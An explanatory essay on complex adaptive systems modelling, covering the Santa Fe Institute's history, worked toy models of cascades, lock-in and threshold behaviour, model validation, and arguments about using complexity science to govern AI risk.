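# Complex adaptive systems modelling and long-term coordination on AI risk

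## What complex adaptive systems are and how their study began

A complex adaptive system consists of many interacting agents that change their behaviour in response to results they jointly produce. Economies, ecosystems, immune systems and cities are the standard examples. Researchers study such systems mostly by computer simulation, and since the mid-1980s many have called their field complexity science. Its best-known centre is the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. Governments and companies that have to manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are in a situation that shares some features of these systems, and some people who work on those risks hope that models of complex adaptive systems can help.

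A stock market with just ten traders can introduce the main ideas. Each trader holds a block of the same share, priced at 100. Each is an agent, a unit that follows its own rule and reacts to what it observes. The rule here is a stop-loss limit, meaning that each trader sells once the price is a set number of points below 100. The first trader's limit is one point, the second's is two, and so on up to ten. Every sale lowers the price by one more point. Suppose bad news takes one point off the price. The first trader sells, which lowers the price to 98, so the second trader sells, and so on until all ten have sold and the price is 89.

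Suppose instead that the second trader waits for a drop of three points. The same news makes the first trader sell, and the price stops at 98. But news that lowers the price by two points still makes every trader sell, and the price ends at 88.

The falling price causes sales, which lower the price further. This is a feedback loop, a chain of effects that returns to its starting point and amplifies or dampens the first change. Here the loop amplifies the fall, but bargain hunters who bought on every dip would dampen it. The spread of selling from one trader to the next is a cascade. The second market's response is nonlinear, meaning out of proportion to the cause. Doubling the shock from one point to two increases the total fall from two points to twelve. There is a tipping point somewhere between those two shocks, a level at which a small further change moves the system into a different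 state. The crash is an example of emergence, a pattern in the whole that is hard to infer from the parts taken singly. The average limit is almost the same in both markets, at 5.5 points in the first and 5.6 in the second, but the same news that crashes the first has little effect on the second.

The order of events also affects the outcome. If the second market receives good news worth two points and then bad news worth two, the price returns to 100 and nobody sells. If the bad news comes first, the price ends at 90. Economists call this path dependence, and use the term lock-in when a state has become very difficult or impossible to leave.

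So far the traders only react. They adapt if they revise their limits afterwards, and those who sold last, at the worst prices, have good reason to set tighter ones. Such a precaution can make sense for one trader yet leave the whole market more fragile. If the second trader in the calmer market goes back to a limit of two points, that market again collapses at the first bad news.

### Simon, Holland and the lack of an agreed definition

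Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gave a rough description of complex systems rather than a formal definition. In it, he wrote that they have a large number of parts "that interact in a nonsimple way", and that inferring the properties of the whole is not trivial even for someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction. Simon meant that this is difficult in practice, and he thought people could study the whole while still believing that the parts explain everything in principle.

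Most of his paper concerns hierarchy, by which he meant systems built from subsystems that have subsystems of their own. He explained its advantage with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles each watch in one run, and if the phone interrupts him, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. If each part carries a one in a hundred chance of interruption, Tempus's chance of finishing a watch he starts is 0.99^1000, or about 44 in a million. Simon calculated that Tempus takes roughly 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

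Simon told his readers not to take that figure seriously as an estimate for biological evolution, but he stood by the lesson that complex forms arise much faster where stable intermediate forms exist. He claimed only that his ideas had "relevance" to other sciences, because "application" would be too strong a word. In *The Architect of Complexity*, the ecologist Simon Levin still counts the paper as required reading, partly for its idea of near-decomposability. In a nearly decomposable system, the parts within each unit interact strongly, while the units interact only weakly with one another, so a researcher can study the units more or less separately.

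John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, studied adaptation. In *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (2006), he defined these systems as having large numbers of components, "often called agents, that interact and adapt or learn". He wrote that they all share four features. Their agents send and receive signals simultaneously. The agents act conditionally, on rules of the form "if this signal is present, do that". They combine groups of rules as building blocks, so they can respond to a new situation for which they have no specific rule. The agents also change over time, usually in ways that improve their performance.

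To improve, an agent has to solve what Holland called the credit assignment problem. A chess player, for example, learns at the end of a game that she has won, but gets little information about which early moves prepared the win. An agent also has to replace bad rules with plausible new ones, and random replacements would help about as much as random lines inserted into a computer program. In Holland's models, each rule has a strength, which works like cash. When the current signals satisfy the conditions of several rules, those rules bid against one another. A winner pays its bid to the rules that supplied its signal, and recovers the money only if a later rule pays it in turn. Credit thus passes back, one transaction at a time, from the final payoff to the steps that made it possible. A genetic algorithm then crossbreeds strong rules to produce substitutes for weak ones.

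In *Complex Adaptive Systems*, Holland described such systems as far from equilibrium throughout their history and forced to keep adapting to "perpetual novelty", for which a mathematics of fixed points and convergence offers few tools. In a 1995 passage reproduced in Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *Hidden order* (2014), he also held that they stay coherent without central direction.

Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of complex adaptive systems. Holland doubted that they needed one, since biology advances rapidly without a sharp definition of "life" or "species". But the definitions in use differ on whether emergent properties can be deduced from the parts. Fabrizio Li Vigni (2025), in *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent*, reports that the field's representatives describe emergent properties as ones that nobody can deduce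 from the microscopic level. Simon had claimed only that the inference is not trivial. The ten traders fit Simon's version but not the stronger one, because anyone can deduce the crash by hand from the list of limits. Simon's version is safer to work with, because a simulation is itself a deduction from the parts, so a pattern that it reproduces cannot be strictly undeducible.

### The Santa Fe Institute

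The phrase "complex adaptive system" goes back at least to 1968, when the sociologist Walter Buckley used it. The Santa Fe Institute, which made the study of these systems a field, began among senior scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Li Vigni lists sixteen founders, eleven of them from Los Alamos. The Los Alamos founders included George Cowan, a veteran of the wartime atomic bomb project who became the institute's first president, and Nicholas Metropolis, who supervised construction of the laboratory's first computer. Founders from elsewhere included Murray Gell-Mann, the Caltech physicist who proposed the quark, and David Pines, a physicist at the University of Illinois. They incorporated in 1984 as the Rio Grande Institute because a local therapeutic service was already called the Santa Fe Institute, and took that name in 1985 after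 the service closed.

Pines (1988), in *Original Foreword to the 1988 edition of Emerging Syntheses in Science*, dates the Santa Fe Institute's two founding workshops to 5–6 October and 10–11 November 1984. Participants remembered the choice of subject differently. Stephen Wolfram, who was 25 at the time, recalls in *My Part in an Origin Story* that a couple of dozen men, mostly in their sixties, were planning a great interdisciplinary university. He asked what they would do if they raised only a few million dollars instead of two billion, then proposed that they concentrate on "complex systems theory". In a 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *Research and study at Santa Fe. The founding workshops*, Gell-Mann instead credited the talks, most of which had turned out to concern simplicity and complexity, and many of them evolution, learning and adaptation. Pines thought in retrospect that the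 common thread had been emergence, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *SFI Press publishes Emerging Syntheses in Science*. Wolfram's account calls for some caution because the subject he says he proposed was close to his own research. The three accounts don't establish who chose the subject, but they do suggest that the founders planned an institute before deciding what it would study.

In 1986 the Santa Fe Institute held its first full-scale workshop on complex adaptive systems. Stuart Kauffman, a physician and theoretical biologist, settled in Santa Fe later that year and became one of its first resident researchers. The institute's *SFI celebrates Thirty Years of Complex Systems Thinking* (2019) quotes him recalling that period: "We thought we were onto something, but we didn't know what."

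Economics was an early test. In 1987 ten economists and ten natural scientists spent ten days at the institute discussing whether it was useful to treat the global economy as an evolving complex system, according to the *Introduction* to SFI Press' *The Economy as an Evolving Complex System IV* (2026). The physicist Philip Anderson and the economist Kenneth Arrow each wrote a closing assessment. Holland and Kauffman were in a working group on techniques with the economist Thomas Sargent. W. Brian Arthur, whose models show how a technology with an early lead can shut out its rivals, joined Anderson in a group on economic patterns. Citibank gave the institute its first private funding, for work on financial markets that did not start from conventional economics.

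Conventional models mostly look for an equilibrium, a state where nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. The Santa Fe economists wanted to know how diverse agents with limited powers of reasoning behave outside equilibrium. This approach is now called complexity economics. In *A Brief History of the Emergence of Complexity Economics*, Beinhocker, Farmer and colleagues (2026) credit the Santa Fe Institute with catalysing it in the 1980s but trace its ideas much further back, in both the social and physical sciences.

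### Why the field works almost entirely on computers

Most complexity institutes own computers but hardly any other scientific instruments. Using the Santa Fe archives and his own interviews, Li Vigni traces this to the founders' training, a shortage of money and a dispute with the neighbours. Members of these institutes tend to argue instead that complex systems, by their nature, require computer modelling. Li Vigni disagrees because other disciplines had studied cells, cities and ecosystems by other means long before, and researchers who simulate a city can also interview its residents.

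The founders were physicists and chemists, and several had used computer simulation in nuclear research. Many expected to bring rigour to the softer sciences, and this was not always welcome. After an early workshop, the archaeologist George Gumerman wrote to Gell-Mann that he was worried by its underlying assumption that archaeologists would do better work if only they learned about complexity from the institute's experts.

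Yet the founders did plan for laboratories. The articles of incorporation provide for them, and Gell-Mann told a founding meeting that there would be experimental work. An archival document sets a fundraising target of $230 million, including $80 million for forty chairs, $60 million for a hundred scientists and $20 million for laboratories, offices and classrooms. The annual budget was about $100,000 in the first year, passed $1 million by 1988 and levelled off at around $12 million in the early 2000s.

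With this money, the institute could afford a house in the residential hills outside the town. In 1993 some neighbours objected, mainly because of traffic, later resale of the property and the loss of green space. The city allowed the purchase on conditions that included a strict ban on laboratories. Bruce Abell, the institute's vice-president, assured officials that the only experiments took place "on whiteboards and computers".

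The quarrel is probably the least important reason the institute has no laboratories. By 1993 it had already worked without them for nine years, and Gell-Mann recalled in 1997 that the founders had always meant to begin with theory and computers. Daniel Stein, a physicist who knew the institute in the 1980s, told Li Vigni that an experimental programme would have cost far more than the founders could raise, and that buying the house merely ended the debate. A zoning decision in one American town cannot by itself explain why institutes in other countries have no laboratories either. Li Vigni's explanation is that they imitated Santa Fe. An institute on its model needs little more than office space, and more than sixty complexity institutes existed by 2012, some of them under directors who had held posts at Santa Fe or followed its work closely. The argument from money and imitation is persuasive.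 Li Vigni can only guess what the field would have become with $230 million, and presents the guess as a hypothesis.

The history matters to anyone who wants to use the models because it bears on validation, the testing of a model's output against data not used to build it. A field without laboratories has to get such data from other people. Holland acknowledged that exploratory simulations define "possibilities not actualities". After hostile press in 1995, the institute's leaders put more emphasis on working with experimentalists elsewhere.

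### Three approaches that people often confuse

People who recommend "a systems approach" may have any of three activities in mind, and success with one is weak evidence for the others.

Systems thinking means reasoning about a problem in terms of its connections, feedback and delays, with or without a formal model. Applied to the ten traders, it might produce a sketch with one arrow from falling prices to sales and another back from sales to falling prices. The sketch shows that a sell-off can feed itself, but not whether a one-point shock is enough to start one.

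System dynamics turns such a sketch into equations. The modeller defines stocks (quantities that accumulate, such as the shares held by nervous traders), the flows that fill or drain them, and the feedback between the two. A computer then calculates how the stocks change over time. The method suits problems caused mainly by accumulation and delay. It usually treats the members of a stock as alike. A modeller who gave all ten traders the average limit, 5.5 or 5.6 points, would predict no sales after a one-point shock and would miss the crash in the first market. Splitting the stock into finer groups fixes this but adds more equations and more numbers to estimate.

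In an agent-based model, each agent follows its own rules, and the overall pattern arises from their interaction. The ten-trader example is an agent-based model small enough to run on paper. Because it includes each trader's limit, it can distinguish the two markets. But real traders do not publish their limits, so the modeller has to measure them, infer them from past behaviour or make them up. In the example, changing one trader's limit by one point determines whether there is a crash. Agent-based models are standard tools in the Santa Fe tradition, along with network theory, cellular automata (grids of cells that update by simple local rules) and methods from statistical physics.

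### The coordination problem

A few firms and a few states largely determine how the most capable AI systems develop. They may be in an AI race, a competition in which developers gain by being first and can move faster by cutting safety work. Each might prefer that everyone slow down but still refuse to slow down alone. They would need coordination, which means adjusting their actions to one another to reach an outcome that none can secure alone. They would have to keep this up for years while the technology changes in ways that none of them can forecast. Analysts call this deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities.

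Complexity science is attractive here because each AI developer sets its pace partly by watching its rivals, and together they produce an industry-wide pace that no one chose. This resembles Holland's description of agents acting on one another's signals without central direction. Holland (1993) regarded complex adaptive systems as above all "social" systems, and expected general principles about them to deepen the understanding of social problems. He later looked forward to "flight simulators" for organisations, in which an experienced official could try out decisions through a video-game-like interface and tell the programmer where the model went wrong. Such a tool could show which policies fail badly across many possible futures, which would make it useful even if it could not predict the future.

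Holland also raised the possibility of lever points, where a simple intervention has a lasting, directed effect, as a vaccine does on the immune system. The idea is appealing for people with little power over a large industry. But he added that there was no theory for finding lever points, and he hoped for one in the longer run.

The field also fits the problem imperfectly in other ways. Holland's systems have large numbers of agents, whereas the leading AI developers are few, know one another and plan several moves ahead. Game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, is more often used for such contests, though the number of agents grows quickly once a model includes suppliers, investors, users and AI systems that act on their own. The new SFI Press collection treats AI as a shock that spreads through a connected economy, much like a pandemic or a climate disaster. That is a different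 problem from getting rival developers to hold back together.

Adaptation may be the hardest part to carry over to AI risk. Holland's agents improve because they act many times and some credit eventually reaches the steps that helped. It may take a decade to see whether a safety rule adopted today worked, and by then its effects may be hard to separate from those of everything else that happened. Some of the feared outcomes would also leave no later chance to apply what was learned.

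## How the models work

Models of complex adaptive systems are easiest to understand when they are small enough to work through by hand, such as a model of a market with ten traders.

### A bar with room for sixty

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes a problem in which 100 people each decide, without consulting one another, whether to go to a bar on Thursday night. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come. They know only how many came in past weeks. Arthur based the problem on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe.

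Each person has several private rules for forecasting attendance. Suppose the last five weekly figures were 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. A rule that repeats last week's number gives 35, and one that uses the number from two weeks ago gives 22. A rule that mirrors last week's number around 50 gives 65, and one based on a five-week cycle gives 76. Everyone tracks how accurate their own rules have lately been and acts on the best, so someone whose best rule gives 35 goes out and someone whose best rule gives 65 stays at home. Afterwards everyone learns the true figure, updates their records and may find that a different rule is now the most accurate.

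No forecast would be correct if everyone used it. If all 100 people expected 35 to attend, they would all go, and if they all expected 65, nobody would.

Arthur wrote several dozen kinds of rule and had a computer give each person a random set of them, such as 6, 12 or 23. Average attendance always converged to 60. To see why, suppose that for some weeks 70 people rely on rules that forecast more than 60. Only the other 30 go. Rules that forecast about 30 now have the best record, so more people rely on them and attendance rises. If too many people switch, the bar is crowded and the low forecasts turn out wrong. In the long run, about 60 per cent of the rules in use forecast fewer than 60 people and the rest forecast more.

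Attendance varies around 60 and never settles, because no steady number can last. If 59 people came every week, all the rules that repeat or average past figures would forecast 59. Everyone who relied on such a rule would go, and the bar would fill. Arthur compares the rules in use to a forest that keeps its outline while individual trees change. Attendance varies without any random input, because the opening figures and each person's rules determine attendance in every later week.

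The model shows that people who cannot agree on a forecast may still, on average, fill a limited space to about its capacity with nobody in charge. But a bar with 80 people one week and 40 the next averages 60 and is overcrowded half the time. Using the model to forecast attendance at a real bar on a given night would require knowing the customers' private rules.

Arthur gave an informal argument for the figure of 60 and thought an exact proof would be difficult. The result also depends on variety among the rules. If every rule always forecast fewer than 60, all 100 people would come every week. Each person's set of rules stayed fixed throughout a run. Arthur said he would be surprised if people who could invent cleverer rules behaved very differently, but he did not test this.

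### Two technologies and a lead of three

At the bar, a popular choice becomes less attractive. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models the opposite case, in which a technology improves as more people adopt it. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each takes whichever of two technologies is worth more to them when they arrive. Half the buyers (type R) naturally prefer technology A, and the other half (type S) naturally prefer B. The table replaces Arthur's symbols with illustrative numbers, where nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already adopted A and B.

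| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + nA | 8 + nB |
| Type S | 8 + nA | 10 + nB |

Suppose the first five buyers are R, S, R, R and R. They all follow their tastes, which gives A four adopters and B one. The next buyer is type S. B is worth 10 + 1 = 11 to her and A is worth 8 + 4 = 12, so she buys A against her own taste. If the next buyer is also type S, A is worth 13 to her and B is still worth 11. Type R buyers wanted A anyway, so everyone buys A from now on.

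A type S buyer switches to A when 8 + nA is greater than 10 + nB, which means A leads by more than two. At a lead of exactly two she is indifferent and, in this example, follows her taste. A lead of three therefore locks in the market, and the same holds for B with the types reversed.

Until then, A's lead rises by one whenever an R arrives and falls by one whenever an S arrives, so it follows a random walk, like the score in a coin-tossing game. A lead of three in either direction is an absorbing barrier, meaning that the walk cannot come back from it. With these numbers, a market takes nine buyers on average to lock in, and about 94 per cent of markets do so by the twenty-first buyer. An observer who knows everyone's tastes can be nearly certain from the start that one technology will take over, but can only guess which.

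The rising returns cause the path dependence. If earlier adopters made no difference, type R would always buy A, type S would always buy B, and the market shares would approach one half. If each technology became less valuable with use, say with a payoff of 10 − nA for A, buyers would avoid any technology that got too far ahead, and the shares would again approach one half.

A market can lock in to a technology that is no worse than its rival, as in the table, where A and B are equally good for buyers as a whole. It can also lock in to the worse one. Suppose that every buyer gets 10 + nA from A and 8 + 2nB from B. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after that. If they had all chosen B, everyone from the fourth buyer on would have been better off. A subsidy could correct this, but a late one would be expensive. In the original example, a subsidy of just over one point would have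 persuaded the sixth buyer to choose B. Ten buyers later, it would have taken more than eleven points.

Arthur's model simplifies the market. Buyers cannot wait, and their choices depend on earlier adoptions but not on expected later ones. Nobody in the model owns the technologies, sets prices or plans against a rival, whereas AI companies do all three. In the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur found that expectations about later buyers' choices can make lock-in more likely, but that both technologies can survive if the gains from further adoption eventually run out. The model shows that small accidents can decide a market under certain conditions, but historical evidence is needed to show whether a real market met those conditions.

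### A crowd with one person changed

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) is about yes-or-no decisions that depend on how many other people have already said yes. Its main example is a riot, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person does. The ten traders' stop-loss limits worked in much the same way, except that they were triggered by a falling price instead of a growing crowd.

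Suppose each of 100 people in a square will riot once a certain number of others are rioting, and that these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, yet a newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as law-abiding people watching a troublemaker.

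In general, let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the changed crowd, it stops at 1 per cent because only one person in a hundred has a threshold of 1 or lower.

Smoother distributions also have tipping points. Granovetter gave 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only its standard deviation, a measure of spread. As the spread increased, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100. He could explain the jump mathematically but saw no obvious sociological reason for it.

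He also drew crowds of 100 at random from a city whose residents had thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent. He calculated that 37 per cent of such crowds contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14 per cent stop after one rioter. Two cities with identical populations could therefore have very different histories of rioting.

This extreme sensitivity depends partly on the assumption that thresholds are rigid. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people join with a probability that rises smoothly as the crowd approaches their threshold, and also let them leave again. In the less noisy of their two main versions, someone with threshold 2 who sees one rioter has about a 45 per cent chance of joining, so a missing person with threshold 1 is a much smaller obstacle. Most of the unpredictability that came from small differences between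 crowds disappeared. An automatic order to sell shares does have a rigid threshold, so Granovetter's version may suit the ten traders better than it suits a crowd.

Threshold models help explain why a group may fail to do something that most of its members want. If each of a hundred firms would accept a safety rule as soon as one other firm had, none of them would go first. Inferring what people want from what their group did is therefore risky. To predict the outcome, however, a modeller would need to know the thresholds, and Granovetter's paper contained no empirical test.

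### An agency that overshoots its target

System dynamics models track totals, while agent-based models track individuals. For example, an agency might have 100 qualified inspectors, with 20 leaving each year and 20 trainees replacing them. The number of inspectors is a stock, and the yearly departures and arrivals are flows. At the start of year 0, the agency raises its target to 140 inspectors. Each year it recruits 20 people to replace the leavers, plus half the current shortfall. When it has too many inspectors, it cuts recruitment by half the surplus. Recruits start work three years after the agency decides to hire them.

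| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 100 | 100 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 170 | 170 | 160 | 145 | 130 | 120 |

The shortfall is still 40 in years 1 and 2, because nobody from the larger intake has qualified yet, so the agency repeats its extra recruitment in both years. When it reaches the target in year 4, the 70 people it recruited in years 2 and 3 are still in training. Only 40 inspectors will leave before those trainees qualify, so the agency ends up with 170. It then cuts recruitment, but the cuts also take three years to have an effect, and by year 11 it is short of inspectors again.

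The feedback loop in this model dampens deviations from the target, but the delay still makes the agency overshoot, even with no outside shock after the target changes. If recruits could start within a year, the shortfall would halve annually and the agency would not overshoot. The agency could also avoid overshooting by subtracting its extra trainees from the shortfall before recruiting. It would then have 120, 130 and 135 inspectors in years 3 to 5, and approach 140 without passing it.

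The exact peak of 170 depends on numbers chosen for the example. The model also treats all inspectors as interchangeable, so it cannot show whether the agency has hired the wrong specialists. Managers can learn from it that a shortage may look just as bad after they have done enough to end it.

### Building a model for real use

All four examples use numbers that make a mechanism easy to see. A model for a real decision needs evidence for both its numbers and its rules.

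The modeller first decides who the agents are, what they can observe and what rules they follow when they respond. Interviews, records and experiments can suggest rules, but the modeller still has many choices to make. The economist Blake LeBaron helped to build an artificial stock market at the Santa Fe Institute. LeBaron (2002) explains in *Building the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market* that its traders could base forecasts only on a short list of signals that the designers had chosen. The traders also never shared rules with one another, which he calls an extreme assumption.

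Modellers then calibrate the model, which means fitting its unknown numbers to data. Suppose an agency recorded 100, 100, 100, 120, 140 and 160 inspectors in years 0 to 5, but the modeller does not know what fraction of the shortfall it tries to close each year. If the fraction is one quarter, the model gives 110, 120 and 130 for the last three years. If it is one half, the model matches the records exactly. Real data never fit this neatly, so modellers look for the values that minimise the total error.

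If the model involves chance, a single run is only one possible history. Modellers repeat the run with different random seeds (the numbers that start a computer's random-number generator) and report how much the results vary. In the technology example, A should win half the time, but its share of wins in a set of 25 runs will often be off by ten percentage points. With 1,000 runs, the typical error falls below two points. More runs cannot correct a wrong rule in the model, because every run uses that rule.

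Sensitivity tests show which assumptions affect the result most. If the agency closes a quarter of its shortfall each year instead of half, the peak falls from 170 inspectors to about 146. Modellers often have to vary several assumptions together. For example, closing half the shortfall each year causes no overshoot when recruits can start within a year, but a large one when they take three years.

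In the first version of the Santa Fe market, the price moved in proportion to the difference between the numbers of buyers and sellers. LeBaron reports that the results depended heavily on the size of this adjustment. A small adjustment produced long trends, and a large one made the price swing back and forth. The later version instead calculated the price at which demand matched the number of shares.

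The last step is to validate the model. In the agency example, the modeller could fit the model to years 0 to 5 and then compare its forecasts for years 6 and 7 with the records. This is harder when there are few past cases. The competition between today's AI developers is a single case with a short history and few participants, so there is little data to hold back for testing.

### Why different rules can fit the same data

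The recorded numbers of inspectors for years 0 to 5 also fit a much simpler rule, that the agency adds 20 inspectors every year from year 3 onward, whatever its target. The recruitment model and this rule both match all six figures exactly, so better fitting cannot distinguish them. Their predictions first differ in year 6, when the recruitment model predicts 170 inspectors and the simpler rule predicts 180. In year 7 they predict 170 and 200.

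Totals carry much less information than the behaviour that produced them. The number of rioters is a single figure, while the crowd has 100 thresholds. A total of one rioter fits Granovetter's changed crowd, but it also fits a crowd of one instigator and 99 people who would never riot. The difference matters to anyone who wants to intervene, because adding a second instigator to each crowd would lead everyone in Granovetter's to riot but produce only two rioters in the other.

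A model can therefore match past data and still wrongly predict the effects of a new policy. Modellers reduce this risk by testing a model against several patterns at once and by collecting data on individuals. They can also look for a past event that changed people's circumstances and check whether the model reproduces how they responded.

### The Santa Fe artificial stock market

The artificial stock market that LeBaron helped to build addressed a disagreement about real markets. Many traders believe in market moods and think they can profit from price trends. Standard theory assumes that prices already reflect all available information, so traders can profit from trends only by luck. Arthur, Holland and colleagues found conditions under which each side was right (*Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market*, 1996).

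Their market had 25 traders, one stock and a bond that paid fixed interest. Each trader had 100 forecasting rules. One rule might be that if the price has risen for three periods and is not too high compared with the dividend, the next price plus dividend will be 96 per cent of the current total. The traders acted on the rules that fitted current conditions and had recently been most accurate. Their demand set the price, and the price then changed the accuracy of their rules. From time to time, Holland's genetic algorithm replaced poor rules with variants of better ones.

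Before the main experiments, Arthur and colleagues checked the program by giving all the traders the forecasts that standard theory prescribes, and confirmed that the market produced the price the theory predicts. They also showed the traders a series of such prices and confirmed that the traders learned roughly the correct forecasts.

They then ran the market for 250,000 periods with each of 25 random seeds, first with slow learning and then with faster learning. When the genetic algorithm revised rules about every 1,000 periods, the price settled close to the theoretical value and the traders traded little. When it revised them about every 250 periods, temporary bubbles and crashes appeared. About three times as many shares changed hands, and rules based on price trends became common and stayed in use. Volatile periods also tended to cluster, as they do in real markets.

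Arthur and colleagues compared these patterns with daily data for IBM shares and found them qualitatively similar. They did not expect the figures to match, because a period in the model does not correspond to a trading day. LeBaron confirms that the builders never calibrated the simulated market to actual data, which he considers acceptable for early qualitative comparisons but a problem for quantitative ones. The model may therefore explain why bubbles form, but it cannot predict when the next crash will happen.

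Later work has cast doubt on part of that explanation. Arthur and colleagues had varied the model's settings and its learning mechanism, and concluded that the complex behaviour was not an artefact of the design. But Ehrentreich (2004), in *A Corrected Version of the Santa Fe Institute Artificial Stock Market Model*, found that the procedure for mutating rules systematically added too many conditions to them. This made faster-learning traders appear to have discovered the value of price trends. In his corrected version, the traders always learned to ignore such signals, although the results agreed only partly with standard theory. Repeating the original runs with more random seeds would not have revealed the problem, because every run used the same procedure.

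On his website, Arthur says he prefers to call this kind of work computer experiments, because it aims to study the consequences of an assumed world, not to reproduce the real one. But he also says there that the theory explains real financial phenomena. That claim needs evidence that real traders learn as the model assumes. The model's ability to produce realistic price patterns is weak evidence of this, because the economists William Brock and Cars Hommes obtained similar price behaviour from a much simpler model with only a few types of trader, as Arthur and colleagues acknowledged in 1996.

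## What unpredictability implies for regulating AI: act early or hold back

People who see AI as part of a complex adaptive system expect their models to have much the same limit as the artificial stock market. They may learn what kinds of trouble to look for, but not when or where it will start. Two groups accept this limit but give governments opposite advice. One wants regulators to act before the evidence is complete, because complete evidence may come too late. The other wants regulators to hold back, because if they cannot predict the technology, they cannot predict how rules will affect it either.

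### The case for acting early

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, two legal scholars and a mathematician, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), make the fullest argument for early action. *Patterns* published the peer-reviewed version, *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, in August 2025. Kolt et al. find five properties of complex systems in AI and its surroundings.

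Growth in AI is nonlinear. Between 2010 and 2024, the computing power that developers used to train a model rose four- to fivefold a year on average. New abilities also arrive unpredictably. A model's average training error falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but they cannot use that curve to predict which tasks the next model will manage. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, to remain beyond AI "for several years at least". OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, solved over 25 per cent of them, while earlier models had solved 2 per cent.

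The other three properties concern how problems spread. Feedback loops arise when a model's output changes the data it later learns from, for example when house price forecasts influence house prices. Cascades can start because many products run on the same few foundation models (large general-purpose models that other firms adapt), so one defect may appear in all of them. Systems with strong feedback and many connections are also prone to tail risks, which are rare but very large losses. Kolt and colleagues imagine an AI system that controls the water supply that cools the data centres AI systems run on.

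Kolt and colleagues draw three proposals from this unpredictability. First, regulators should be able to intervene early and on a large scale. If a popular trading tool has a flaw, they may have to act before the losses appear, and in every firm that uses the tool. Human inspectors could hardly manage that, so Kolt and colleagues accept automated oversight despite its shortcomings. Second, governance should be adaptive, with rules and institutions built to be revised as evidence arrives. Third, the standard of evidence should be lower for risks that could spread quickly. Interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, might be enough to justify tighter safety standards.

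The third proposal is a form of the precautionary principle, which environmental lawyers have argued about for decades. Under the mild version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious damage. A much stronger version requires innovators to prove that their products are safe. The bioethicists Søren Holm and John Harris objected that such a rule would block scientific advance altogether, as *Ethics of Clinical Science in a Public Health Emergency* recounts. Nordgren (2023), in *Pandemics and the precautionary principle*, argues that the principle is defensible as a general direction that doesn't prescribe a specific action, which leaves regulators to decide how much precaution is enough. Kolt and colleagues argue that precaution makes most sense when a risk is likely to spread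 fast and exponentially, and when the AI system has many connections to other systems.

LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues (2024), in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, apply similar ideas to international institutions. They start from the Collingridge dilemma, in which a society may depend on a technology too heavily to change course by the time it understands the risks. A suitable institution would therefore have to expand quickly after a surprise, work across borders, guard against monopoly and keep its scientific analysis up to date with AI. They propose a global observatory that would record incidents, assess risks and identify the thresholds at which risks become unacceptable.

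LaForge and colleagues also advise policymakers to look for leverage points, which resemble Holland's lever points, and they name computing power and training data as two of them. If countries paid jointly for public computing centres, smaller firms and poorer nations could compete with the few companies that now control both. LaForge and colleagues do not supply the theory Holland hoped for, which would show how to find such points, and they identify their historical example, the trading rules of the Bretton Woods era, in hindsight. Computing power is still a plausible choice, but for an economic reason, which is that it is scarce and a few firms own most of it.

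Kondor, Hafez and colleagues (2024), in *Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence*, doubt that experts can compile a reliable list of AI risks. Assessors usually rate known dangers by likelihood and damage. This method deals poorly with interactions between risks and misses harms that look negligible individually but add up over decades, such as the effect of many automated decisions on inequality. Kondor and colleagues want assessors to use models with long-term feedback and to involve the people whom the systems affect. As a precedent, they cite the dispute over neonicotinoid insecticides, in which beekeepers' practical experience clashed with what policymakers and the agricultural industry accepted as evidence. They add that a mistaken risk assessment can itself cause harm, possibly most of all to groups who had no part in it.

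### Two disputed properties

LaForge and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about whether language models really gain abilities suddenly. Wei and colleagues reported such jumps in 2022. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps may come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model passes only if it gets all ten right. A model that has a 50 per cent chance at each step passes about 0.1 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent per step it passes about 3 per cent of the time, and at 90 per cent about 35 per cent. If its skill at single steps grows steadily, its pass rate stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

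Someone who wants to use a model for a ten-step cyberattack needs it to complete every step, so the danger arrives in a jump. But testers can anticipate the jump by measuring how well the model performs single steps. This weakens the case for regulating without evidence and gives regulators a reason to fund such testing.

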